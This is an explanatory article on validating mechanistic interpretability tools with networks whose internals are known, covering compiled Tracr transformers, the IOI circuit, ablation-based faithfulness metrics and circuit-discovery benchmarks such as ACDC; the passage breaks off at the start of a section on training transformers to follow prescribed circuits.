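# Testing interpretability tools on neural networks built with known structure

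## Why interpretability tools need networks whose workings are known

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial-intelligence research that examines a neural network's weights and internal activity to try to explain how the network computes its outputs. Its tools return explanations such as a list of the components that matter for a task, a dictionary of the concepts that a layer represents, or a sentence about what one component does. These explanations are hard to check because nobody writes down the method that a trained network carries out. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training data, but the training procedure, gradient descent, sets millions or billions of weights through small repeated corrections. A researcher therefore has no known correct explanation to compare with the one a tool returns.

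One way around this is to build a network for which the answer is known beforehand. In a designed network, the makers fix some or all of the structure, features or behaviour in advance. This provides ground truth, a known correct answer that a tool's explanation can be scored against. An ordinarily trained network learns from a task alone, with no prescribed internal structure.

### The parts of a transformer

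Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which presents a compiler from written programs to transformer weights, describes the residual stream as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

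Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the state of the residual stream after layer *L* is

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where h_0 is the initial vector, a_k is the output of the attention part of layer *k* and m_k the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this sum as central to mechanistic analysis, because it splits the computation into separate contributions. A researcher can take one term out and see what happens.

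Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and writes the result to the residual stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero) and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, a language model often used in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in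 each.

### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or a name having occurred before. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations rather than a single neuron. The projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

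Representing features as directions may also explain why single neurons respond to several concepts. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use such overlapping directions to store many more features than they have dimensions. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the overlap by rewriting activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Dictionary methods can also return interpretable features where no superposition exists, which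 is a problem for judging a tool by how sensible its output looks.

While features describe what a network represents, a circuit describes how the network gets from input to output. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given computation. The components, or nodes, are usually attention heads and MLPs, and the connections, or edges, carry one component's output to another.

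### A circuit found by hand

The best-known circuit in a language model performs a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher score (logit) than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average.

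They worked backwards from the output, at each stage looking for the heads that directly influenced those already found, and identified 26 attention heads in seven groups. Three groups make up most of the explanation. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that information to the name-mover heads and steer their attention away from "John". The name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

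The evidence for such a story comes largely from ablation, which means replacing a component's activation and recording what changes. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs.
- Resample ablation copies in the activation that the same component has on a different input. Researchers also know it as activation patching or an interchange intervention.

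Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different information. If a name-mover head is about to write "Mary", zero ablation removes the head's entire contribution, including the signal that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead replaced the head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This mean ablation obscures which name comes next but keeps the signal that it is a name. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on a different sentence, such as one about Gary and Nora, so later layers receive a normal-looking signal with the wrong content.

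Researchers test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. The circuit's faithfulness is how well it then reproduces the full network's output. The IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

### How a faithful circuit can be wrong

The circuit's 87% faithfulness score settles less than it seems to, as Wang and colleagues themselves showed. When they knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. If a network contains two complete copies of a mechanism, a circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful but incomplete. They therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to keep matching when the same heads are removed from both. Random removals revealed little discrepancy, but a search for the worst removals found sets of heads for which the two differed by 3.09, or 87%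 of the original logit difference. A cruder circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, while the circuit that included them missed by 0.46, so the cruder circuit is at least as good if judged by faithfulness alone.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how the experimenter ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-scored the same IOI circuit under several reasonable-looking procedures. The score rose substantially when they ablated edges rather than whole heads, which the original work had ablated. It tended to fall when they used resample ablation or ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave more than 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network does, and others gave less than 0%, meaning that it favoured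 the wrong name. The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Scores for single sentences varied widely around the average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same procedure.

Even a better standard of faithfulness may not single out the true explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether it would in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then enumerated every circuit in it and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also worked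 in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interchange interventions exactly as each algorithm predicts. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count, so large models that perform many tasks may be more constrained. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear with scale. They also raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That seems fair for a tool used only to steer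 a model, but most circuit papers claim to have found the mechanism the network actually uses, and the argument does not support that claim.

The IOI circuit is still a hypothesis with decent evidence behind it. Wang and colleagues used it to predict that sentences in which both names occur twice would cause the model to make more mistakes, and the model's rate of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. They concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit. But it becomes a problem when later researchers use the circuit as an answer key, because if a tool's results differ from it, the tool may be wrong or may have detected something the circuit's discoverers missed.

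For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an automated researcher on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and graded its descriptions of components against published expert descriptions for six circuits. They found two problems with this method. First, the published descriptions can be unreliable. The system disagreed with the experts about a head in the model Pythia-160M, which they had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary text passages, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so the label is doubtful at best. The second problem is specific to tools that contain a language model. On at least one of the tasks, Claude showed signs of having memorised the published circuit, so a tool's agreement with the experts can come from memory.

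Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that before trusting any procedure for checking circuits, a researcher needs to see it distinguish true circuits from false ones, which requires some networks whose true circuit is known. Their paper, *INTERPBENCH*, offers a set of transformers trained to follow prescribed circuits.

### Scoring a tool against a known answer

With a known circuit, grading becomes a matter of counting. Suppose a small designed network has 10 connections, of which 3 are in the circuit. A circuit-discovery tool gives each connection an importance score, and the three correct ones come out in first, third and sixth place. How good the tool looks depends on where the researcher draws the line:

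| Connections returned | Correct ones among them | Precision | Recall | Share of the 7 wrong ones returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% | 0/7 = 0% |
| Top 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% | 1/7 = 14% |
| Top 6 | 3 | 3/6 = 50% | 3/3 = 100% | 3/7 = 43% |
| All 10 | 3 | 3/10 = 30% | 3/3 = 100% | 7/7 = 100% |

Precision is the share of returned connections that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's connections that the tool returned. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision but lowers recall.

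To avoid picking a cut-off, researchers plot recall against the last column for every possible cut-off, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under it, the AUROC. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen correct connection ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. The correct connections are in first, third and sixth place, above 7, 6 and 4 wrong ones respectively, so the AUROC is 17/21, about 0.81. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

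A high AUROC can overstate how well a tool works when the circuit is a small part of a large network. For example, if 10 of a network's 1,000 connections are in the circuit, a tool can rank 50 wrong connections above all 10 correct ones and still score 940/990, or about 0.95.

Even when all of a network's weights are known, there is still a choice about what counts as the circuit, and a benchmark has to state it. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny compiled transformer that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries information only about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information and breaks the network, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count under resample ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy and so changes nothing. An earlier evaluation had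 used zero ablation to define the correct circuit but tested three tools that use resample ablation, and none of them fully recovered it. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once the same kind of ablation was used for both.

### Two precursors

The idea of testing methods on a system that is already understood is older than transformer interpretability. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors, and they treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a behaviour.

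They disabled the transistors one at a time, the chip's equivalent of ablation. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. These implement simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need at that moment, though an incautious observer might call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Other methods did no better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn but had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which regions influence which others got some links right but missed that the accumulator, the chip's working store for arithmetic, affects the chip's registers. A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few signals recovered the chip's clock but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

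Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the chip but fell well short of an understanding that any student of computer architecture would recognise. They saw little reason to expect methods that failed on the chip to do better on the brain, which is more complex, though they acknowledged the common objection that one should be wary of generalising from a chip designed by a small team of engineers to a brain produced by evolution. Researchers disagree in the same way about whether results from designed neural networks generalise to networks trained by gradient descent.

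The second precursor concerns image classifiers. Attribution methods mark the pixels that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, but nobody could tell whether the marks were right. Several groups therefore designed training data so that they would know what a classifier relied on. Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), pasted objects onto photographs of scenes and trained classifiers to name either the object or the scene, so they knew the relative importance of the two in advance. Some attribution methods were more likely than others to highlight features that did not matter. Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), trained classifiers on images whose backgrounds gave away the label. The methods they tested could expose that flaw but did not reliably identify mislabelled training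 examples, and the people in their study mostly ignored the highlighted pixels and judged a classifier by its predictions. Yilun Zhou and colleagues, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), altered inputs and reassigned labels so that a model could reach high accuracy only by relying on the alteration, and reported several deficiencies in the common methods.

These image tests determine which features of the input a network must rely on, but gradient descent determines the network's internal computation. The tests therefore cannot be used to check claims about circuits.

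### Five kinds of designed network

Later studies differ in what they prescribe. In general, the more the makers prescribe, the more of a tool's output they can grade, and the less gradient descent shapes the result. Artificial activations are a partial exception, since they imitate the inside of a network without an actual network.

| Kind | What the makers know | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
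| Compiled transformers | Every weight, and with them the circuit | Nothing |
| Semi-synthetic transformers, which follow a prescribed circuit | The circuit | The weights that implement it |
| Small trained networks with known input features | The features of the input | The weights, including how the network stores the features |
| Artificial activations | The feature directions | Nothing in the data; only the tool under test learns |
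| Ordinary networks with a planted behaviour | The behaviour only | The weights and the whole mechanism behind the behaviour |

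## Transformers compiled from written programs

Compiled transformers offer the most complete ground truth of the five kinds. A person writes a short program, and a compiler computes the weights of a transformer that carries it out, without any training. Most of this research uses Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023. Tracr accepts programs in RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) as a model of what transformers compute.

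### The RASP language

A transformer processes all token positions in parallel, so a RASP program also works on whole sequences. Its variables are sequence operations, which take the input sequence and return one of the same length. RASP has two built in, `tokens` and `indices`, and the programmer derives everything else from them. On the input "hello", `tokens` returns the letters h, e, l, l, o, and `indices` returns their positions, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

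An elementwise operation changes the value at each position without using values from other positions. For example, `3 * indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

Two operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions. Select compares every position in one sequence with every position in another and returns a grid of ones and zeros, called the selector. For each row of the grid, aggregate averages the values of another sequence at the marked positions. Suppose a program runs `select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)` on a three-letter input. The first row marks positions whose index is below 1, which is only the first position. The second row marks none, because no index is below 0, and the third marks the two positions whose index is below 2. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 with this selector gives 10, 0 and 15, with 0 in the second place because that row has nothing to average.

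Each element of the language corresponds roughly to a part of a transformer:

| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Sequence operation | Contents of the residual stream |
| Elementwise operation | MLP layer |
| Selector | Attention pattern of one head |
| Select followed by aggregate | Whole attention head |

A selector only approximates an attention head. A head can spread its weight unevenly across positions, whereas a selector only includes or excludes each one. A head's softmax weights also sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing, which the second row of the selector above requires.

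### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Tracr restricts RASP a little to get around such mismatches. Every input must begin with a marker token, which gives a head somewhere to attend when a row of the selector is empty. The programmer must also treat each variable as either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable uses one dimension for each value it can take, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable uses a single dimension, which holds the number.

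The last restriction is that a program may not combine selectors with "and" or "or". If a head implemented "or" by adding the scores of two selectors, a position that satisfies both would get 2 and a position that satisfies only one would get 1. Tracr uses a very steep softmax, so nearly all the weight would go to positions that satisfy both, although "or" should treat all of these positions alike. A programmer can get the effect of "and" or "or" by first creating a variable whose values are pairs, but this multiplies the number of dimensions. Even so, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the original RASP paper after rewriting a few of them.

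Compilation takes six steps:

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph. The input tokens and positions are the starting points, each operation is a node, and the program's output is the end point.
2. It works out which values each node could take. The list is finite because the program is deterministic and the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed. Tracr needs it to know how many dimensions a categorical variable requires.
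3. It translates each node separately, turning elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that every block comes after the ones it depends on. It uses rules of thumb for this and sometimes produces more layers than necessary.
5. It builds the residual stream by giving every variable its own subspace, at right angles to all the others, and stacks the blocks in order.
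6. It merges blocks that run in parallel and writes everything out as ordinary weight matrices.

The blocks in step 3 come from a library that Tracr's developers designed by hand. An MLP with categorical input and output is a lookup table. An MLP for numbers divides its input range into small intervals and returns a stored value for each. In an attention head, selected positions get a score of 1 and unselected ones get 0. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, so the selected positions share the weight equally and the rest get practically none. In most heads the starting marker gets a score of one half, or 50 after the multiplication, so it gets practically no weight when another position is selected and all of it when none is.

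The separate subspaces in step 5 are necessary because step 3 translates each operation independently, and the resulting blocks must share a residual stream without interfering with one another. When a block reads a variable along one direction, anything other blocks have written at right angles to that direction contributes exactly zero, so there is none of the interference that superposition would cause. Tracr also reserves each variable's subspace through the whole network, even if only one layer uses it, so no later block can overwrite it. This makes the residual stream wide and wasteful, but researchers can name every dimension in it.

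### A program that counts x's

The main example in the Tracr paper is `frac_prevs`, a program that returns, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". The previous section mentioned a compiled transformer for this task, on which the correct circuit depended on the type of ablation. The program has three lines:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0.
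- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions.

On the input "x a c x", the values are:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Characters that `prevs` selects | x | x, a | x, a, c | x, a, c, x |
| `frac_prevs` | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

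The compiled transformer has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, which encode the token and its position as categorical variables. At the position of "a", for instance, the dimensions for "the token is a" and "the index is 1" both contain 1. One of the twelve always contains 1, for use as a constant. The remaining two dimensions start empty and are reserved for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

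The network has four layers, two of which do nothing. Tracr's architecture alternates attention and MLP layers and always starts with attention, but this program's first step needs an MLP, so the first attention layer leaves the residual stream unchanged. The first MLP reads the token dimensions and writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the dimension for `is_x`. The second attention layer uses the position dimensions to select which positions to attend to, averages `is_x` over them, and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into the dimension for `frac_prevs`. The second MLP changes nothing, and the output stage reads the answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

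`sort_unique`, which sorts a list of distinct numbers, uses two attention layers. The first layer, with the MLP after it, counts how many numbers are smaller than each number, and the second moves each number to the position given by its count. In the list 3, 1, 2, two numbers are smaller than 3, so 3 moves to position 2, counting from zero.

Counting is awkward for an attention head because a head computes averages. Tracr solves this with the starting marker. The head attends equally to the marker and to the *w* selected positions. The marker has value 1 and the other positions have value 0, so the head outputs 1/(1 + *w*). The MLP then recovers *w* by taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1. When *w* = 2, for example, the head outputs 1/3, and the MLP computes 3 − 1 = 2.

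### What Tracr leaves out

Compiled transformers differ from language models in several ways that matter for testing tools. They have no layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer. Their queries and keys must be categorical, so a computed fraction such as `frac_prevs` cannot directly determine where a head attends. A head can pass on a categorical value only if it attends to a single token, because an average of two categories is not a category. A RASP program returns one answer at each position, while a language model returns probabilities for the next token. Lindner and colleagues point out that circuits in real models often consist of components that raise or lower the probability of certain tokens, which RASP cannot express.

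Most of the weights in a compiled transformer are zero, whereas gradient descent tends to produce matrices in which nearly every entry is nonzero. There is no superposition, since every variable has its own dimensions. Those dimensions line up with individual entries of the activation vector, so anyone can follow the computation by printing the activations. A tool could do well on such a network by exploiting this alignment and then fail on networks that lack it. Rotating the residual stream would hide the alignment without changing the computation. Lindner and colleagues also experimented with compressing the stream by gradient descent.

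Finally, the method only works for tasks that people already know how to solve in RASP, because someone has to write the program. Nobody knows how to write a program that predicts English text, and Lindner and colleagues expect that no one will ever compile a full language model. Dan Friedman and colleagues have since trained transformers that can be converted into programs, so nobody has to write the program first. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled transformers as a minimum bar for a tool, not as full validation. They add that a method that works on trained networks might still fail on compiled ones, because it relies on some property that only trained networks have.

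### More programs and other compilers

Later work tried to loosen these limits by producing more programs and by writing more capable compilers. *TracrBench* (2024) is a set of 121 compiled transformers that came out of an attempt to have language models write the RASP code. The attempt worked for easier programs, but performance fell quickly as the programs became harder. *TracrBench* attributes this to the scarcity of Tracr code for models to learn from and predicts that better models would manage more. The result applies to the language models of 2024, so it is a poor guide to what current ones could write. The set is meant for testing finished methods. *TracrBench* advises against using it to develop new ones because it is small and its weights differ so much from trained weights, both in how many are zero and in matrix rank (roughly, how many independent directions a matrix acts on).

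*ALTA* (2024) presents a different language and compiler. An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads that move information between positions, and a function that the MLP applies to the variables at each position. The main difference from Tracr is that all the layers share the same weights, and the number of layers can depend on the input. The compiled network can therefore run a loop, repeating one step as often as a problem requires. ALTA includes an interpreter that runs the program symbolically, so a programmer can check the logic before producing any weights. ALTA supports many deterministic algorithms but has limited support for numerical computation and, like RASP, none for probabilistic outputs.

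*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler for a language that can in principle express any computation. The compiler produces a modified transformer that uses discrete attention. This language widens the choice of test programs, but it doesn't make the compiled weights more like trained weights, which is the more serious limitation for someone testing a tool.

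### How ACDC searches for a circuit

Researchers have tested circuit discovery tools on compiled transformers more than any other kind. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automates the repeated ablations that people had used to find circuits such as the one for indirect object identification.

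ACDC treats the network as a graph and begins with every connection in place. Working back from the output towards the input, it applies resample ablation to each component's incoming connections one at a time, replacing each connection's value with its value on a corrupted input that does not produce the behaviour under study. It then measures how far the output has moved from that of the full network, using KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) for language models and squared error for Tracr models. If removing a connection increases the discrepancy by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it permanently; otherwise the connection stays. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

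On `frac_prevs`, ACDC's search would go roughly as follows. It would keep the connection from the second attention layer to the output, because removing it makes the output wrong. It would remove the direct connection from the input embeddings to the output, which carries nothing that the output stage uses. It would keep the connection from the MLP to the attention layer, which carries the `is_x` values that the layer uses. The connection from the input embeddings to the attention layer carries the token positions. ACDC deletes it under resample ablation but keeps it under zero ablation.

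Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC to GPT-2 small on the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had identified all 68 by hand.

They compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted to the task. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to switch off, balancing the accuracy of the remaining network against its size. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

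### Scores on Tracr models

Conmy and colleagues ran all three tools on two Tracr models, one for `frac_prevs` (which they call xproportion) and one that reverses a list. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold. With activations from corrupted inputs, all three did badly. These are the tests in which Miller and colleagues found the mismatched answer key, and the table gives the scores before and after they corrected it:

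| Area under the ROC curve, by connection | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| xproportion, original key | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| List reversal, original key | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |
| Both models, corrected key | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |

The original scores can be misleadingly low because Conmy and colleagues drew the ROC curve at its lowest possible height between measured points. With few points, this can push the area under the curve well below 0.5, so a score of 0.2 doesn't necessarily mean that a tool ranked connections worse than chance. Their paper is also inconsistent about list reversal: ACDC has the best score of the three in the text, but HISP is well ahead in the results table.

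Miller and colleagues also rewrote Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score connections directly. Both tools originally scored components, and Conmy and colleagues had counted a connection as found whenever the components at both ends scored highly enough. That can make a correct ranking impossible, since two important components may have an unimportant connection between them. The perfect results for these two tools therefore reflect changes to both the tools and the key. ACDC had worked on connections from the start.

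*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a newer method that learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. It also recovered the circuits for the same two programs perfectly.

### Why perfect scores separate tools poorly

Four tools that work in different ways thus have perfect scores on the same two programs, so the test cannot rank them, partly because the models are so small. Without its two idle layers, the xproportion model has four nodes: the input, one MLP, one attention head and the output. If the head counts as a single node, there are six possible connections between them, and under resample ablation three of these make up the circuit. There are 20 ways to choose three connections from six, so a tool that ranked them at random would put the right three on top one time in 20. The researchers' graphs are somewhat finer, because they split each head's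 input into query, key and value, but they still have far fewer connections than the 32,000 in GPT-2 small.

Compiled weights are also clean, so ablating an unused connection in a Tracr model should change the output by zero or almost zero, while ablating a necessary one ruins the answer. Almost any threshold can separate the two, which would explain why ACDC with zero ablation succeeded at every positive threshold. In a trained network, many connections have small effects, and the choice of threshold determines which of them end up in the circuit.

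Compiled transformers also lack some structures that cause problems for circuit-discovery tools. For example, the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small includes negative heads, which lower the score of the right name. In tests by Conmy and colleagues, ACDC missed these heads when it optimised the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names. When it used KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. A programmer has no reason to write a step that works against the program's answer, so the Tracr tests could not have exposed this weakness. Compiled transformers also lack backup heads, unless someone deliberately writes a redundant program.

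On GPT-2 small, however, the tools' scores differ. For indirect object identification, ACDC scored 0.869, Subnetwork Probing 0.823 and HISP 0.789 when all three used KL divergence. When they optimised the difference in name scores instead, HISP led with 0.836 and ACDC fell to 0.589. The answer key was a circuit that researchers had found by hand, which Conmy and colleagues believe probably includes unnecessary connections and misses important ones. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports a similar pattern. Its method tied with earlier ones on the compiled programs, where the correct circuit is known, and beat them on more complex tasks, where the correct circuit is uncertain.

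A failure on a compiled transformer would still be worth investigating, since a tool that cannot find a three-connection circuit is unlikely to find a large one. In the one prominent case so far, the investigation uncovered an error in the benchmark, which was useful but gave no reason to prefer one tool over another. Adding the rest of the *TracrBench* programs would make tools less likely to succeed by chance, though all of these programs have the same clean weights.

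### Harder tests that use the whole program

The makers of a compiled transformer know its circuit and also what every component computes. Two studies have used the latter for more demanding tests.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to read a compiled transformer's weights and write out the RASP program it was compiled from. Tracr made this possible by supplying unlimited training data. They generated random programs of 5 to 12 lines and discarded those that did not compile properly, leaving about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights. Their decompiler is also a transformer, modeled on OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. It takes each weight matrix as one input token and produces the program piece by piece.

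On 1,000 new programs from the same generator, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly. Another 47% of its outputs differed from the original code but gave the same results, so 73% were functionally equivalent. The rate at which it recovered the actual mechanism lies between these two figures, because code that differs from the original can still compile to the same weights, and functionally equivalent code can use a different algorithm. When Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their random programs on 1,000 inputs, about 60% behaved identically to at least one other program in the sample, but only about 5% had duplicate code.

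The decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled, which rules out the same approach for large models unless that ratio falls a great deal. Thurnherr and Riesen also stress that compiled weights are sparse, while training produces dense ones. They suggest training the decompiler on compressed Tracr models as a step towards handling dense weights.

The second study, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), tests whether two networks use the same algorithm without trying to identify it. Sun and Toneva used RASP to hard-code six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then used the training method of Gupta and colleagues to make 100 variants of each transformer, with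 different architectures and weights but the same algorithm as the original. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy reveals little about which algorithm a variant uses.

The test measures whether a network's internal activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of a second network. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0. If the variant is no closer than the second network on average, the score is near 1, and the test classifies the first and second networks as using the same algorithm. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs with one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The average within the sorting group was 0.43, so the test also detected similarity among the four sorting algorithms.

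These scores vary with the similarity of the algorithms, which makes them more informative than uniformly perfect circuit scores. However, all 100 variants of an algorithm derive from a single hand-coded transformer. Some of their similarity could come from that shared origin, and the test might be less able to match two networks that developed the same algorithm independently.

### Installing programs in a trained network

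Written programs can also replace parts of a trained network. Lindner and colleagues proposed this as a way to measure understanding, since researchers who know what a component does should be able to replace it with a program that does the same thing. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already tried something similar on a small transformer trained to do modular addition, and found that replacing some components with their own idealised versions could improve its performance.

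*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies the idea to attention heads in GPT-2 and other language models. For each head, it selects the synthesised program whose attention pattern best overlaps with the real one. Heads in early layers were generally harder to approximate than those in later layers. The more important test replaces the real patterns with the programs' patterns in more and more heads and measures the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Matching a head's pattern is not enough in this test, because some heads contribute so little that nearly any replacement would do. The heads with the best overlap were replaced first, and these were largely such heads, known as attention sinks, which put most of their weight on one uninformative token. The programs did better than ablation only in the heads replaced later, so the evidence for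 the explanations comes from those heads.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, made the replacement permanent to prove properties of the resulting model. Somani started with a model the size of GPT-2 small, with attention and activation functions that make exact verification easier, and with layer normalisation removed after training. The model had to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. A search found programs to replace the attention patterns of two heads that seemed to carry out the task.

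Retraining the whole model around the programs eventually produced the right answers, but the model no longer needed the programs, since removing both changed none of its decisions. Somani then found that the model from before the programs were inserted still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly without the two heads, so it already had another way of doing the task. Somani therefore trained only the matrices through which the program heads read and write, and froze everything else. This gave correct answers on all 1,280 prompts, and one of the two heads was unnecessary. The remaining circuit had three connections, from the input embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the program head, and from the head to the output. Somani verified in exact arithmetic that this circuit gives the right answer on every listed prompt, and that removing any one connection makes it fail on 640 of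 them.

The installation raised the model's perplexity only slightly, from 24.67 to 25.57. But the proof covers only the listed prompts, and Somani reports an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The proof also does not show that the original head had been following the program. For a closely related task with brackets, the only circuit that got every held-out prompt right included all 144 attention heads, and Somani did not build a program version.

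The modified model is also harder to use as an answer key for other tools because it still contains the second route, which Somani froze but did not remove. If a circuit-discovery tool returned this route instead of the installed one, its output would not match the key, even though the route is real. Backup heads cause the same difficulty in the circuit for indirect object identification.

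## Transformers trained to follow a prescribed circuit

Gradient descent can also produce a network with a known circuit if the training objective covers both the network's answers and how it computes them. These semi-synthetic transformers have dense weights, like ordinarily trained networks. Their ground truth is less certain than that of compiled transformers, in which the compiler puts every step where the program requires it. A trained network can do well on its objective without quite following the prescribed circuit, so its makers have to check that it follows the circuit.

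### Training with interchange interventions

The training method uses interchange interventions, the same activation swaps as in resample ablation. IntInv(M, b, s, V) is the output of model M on a base input b when the activation of component V is replaced with its activation on a source input s.

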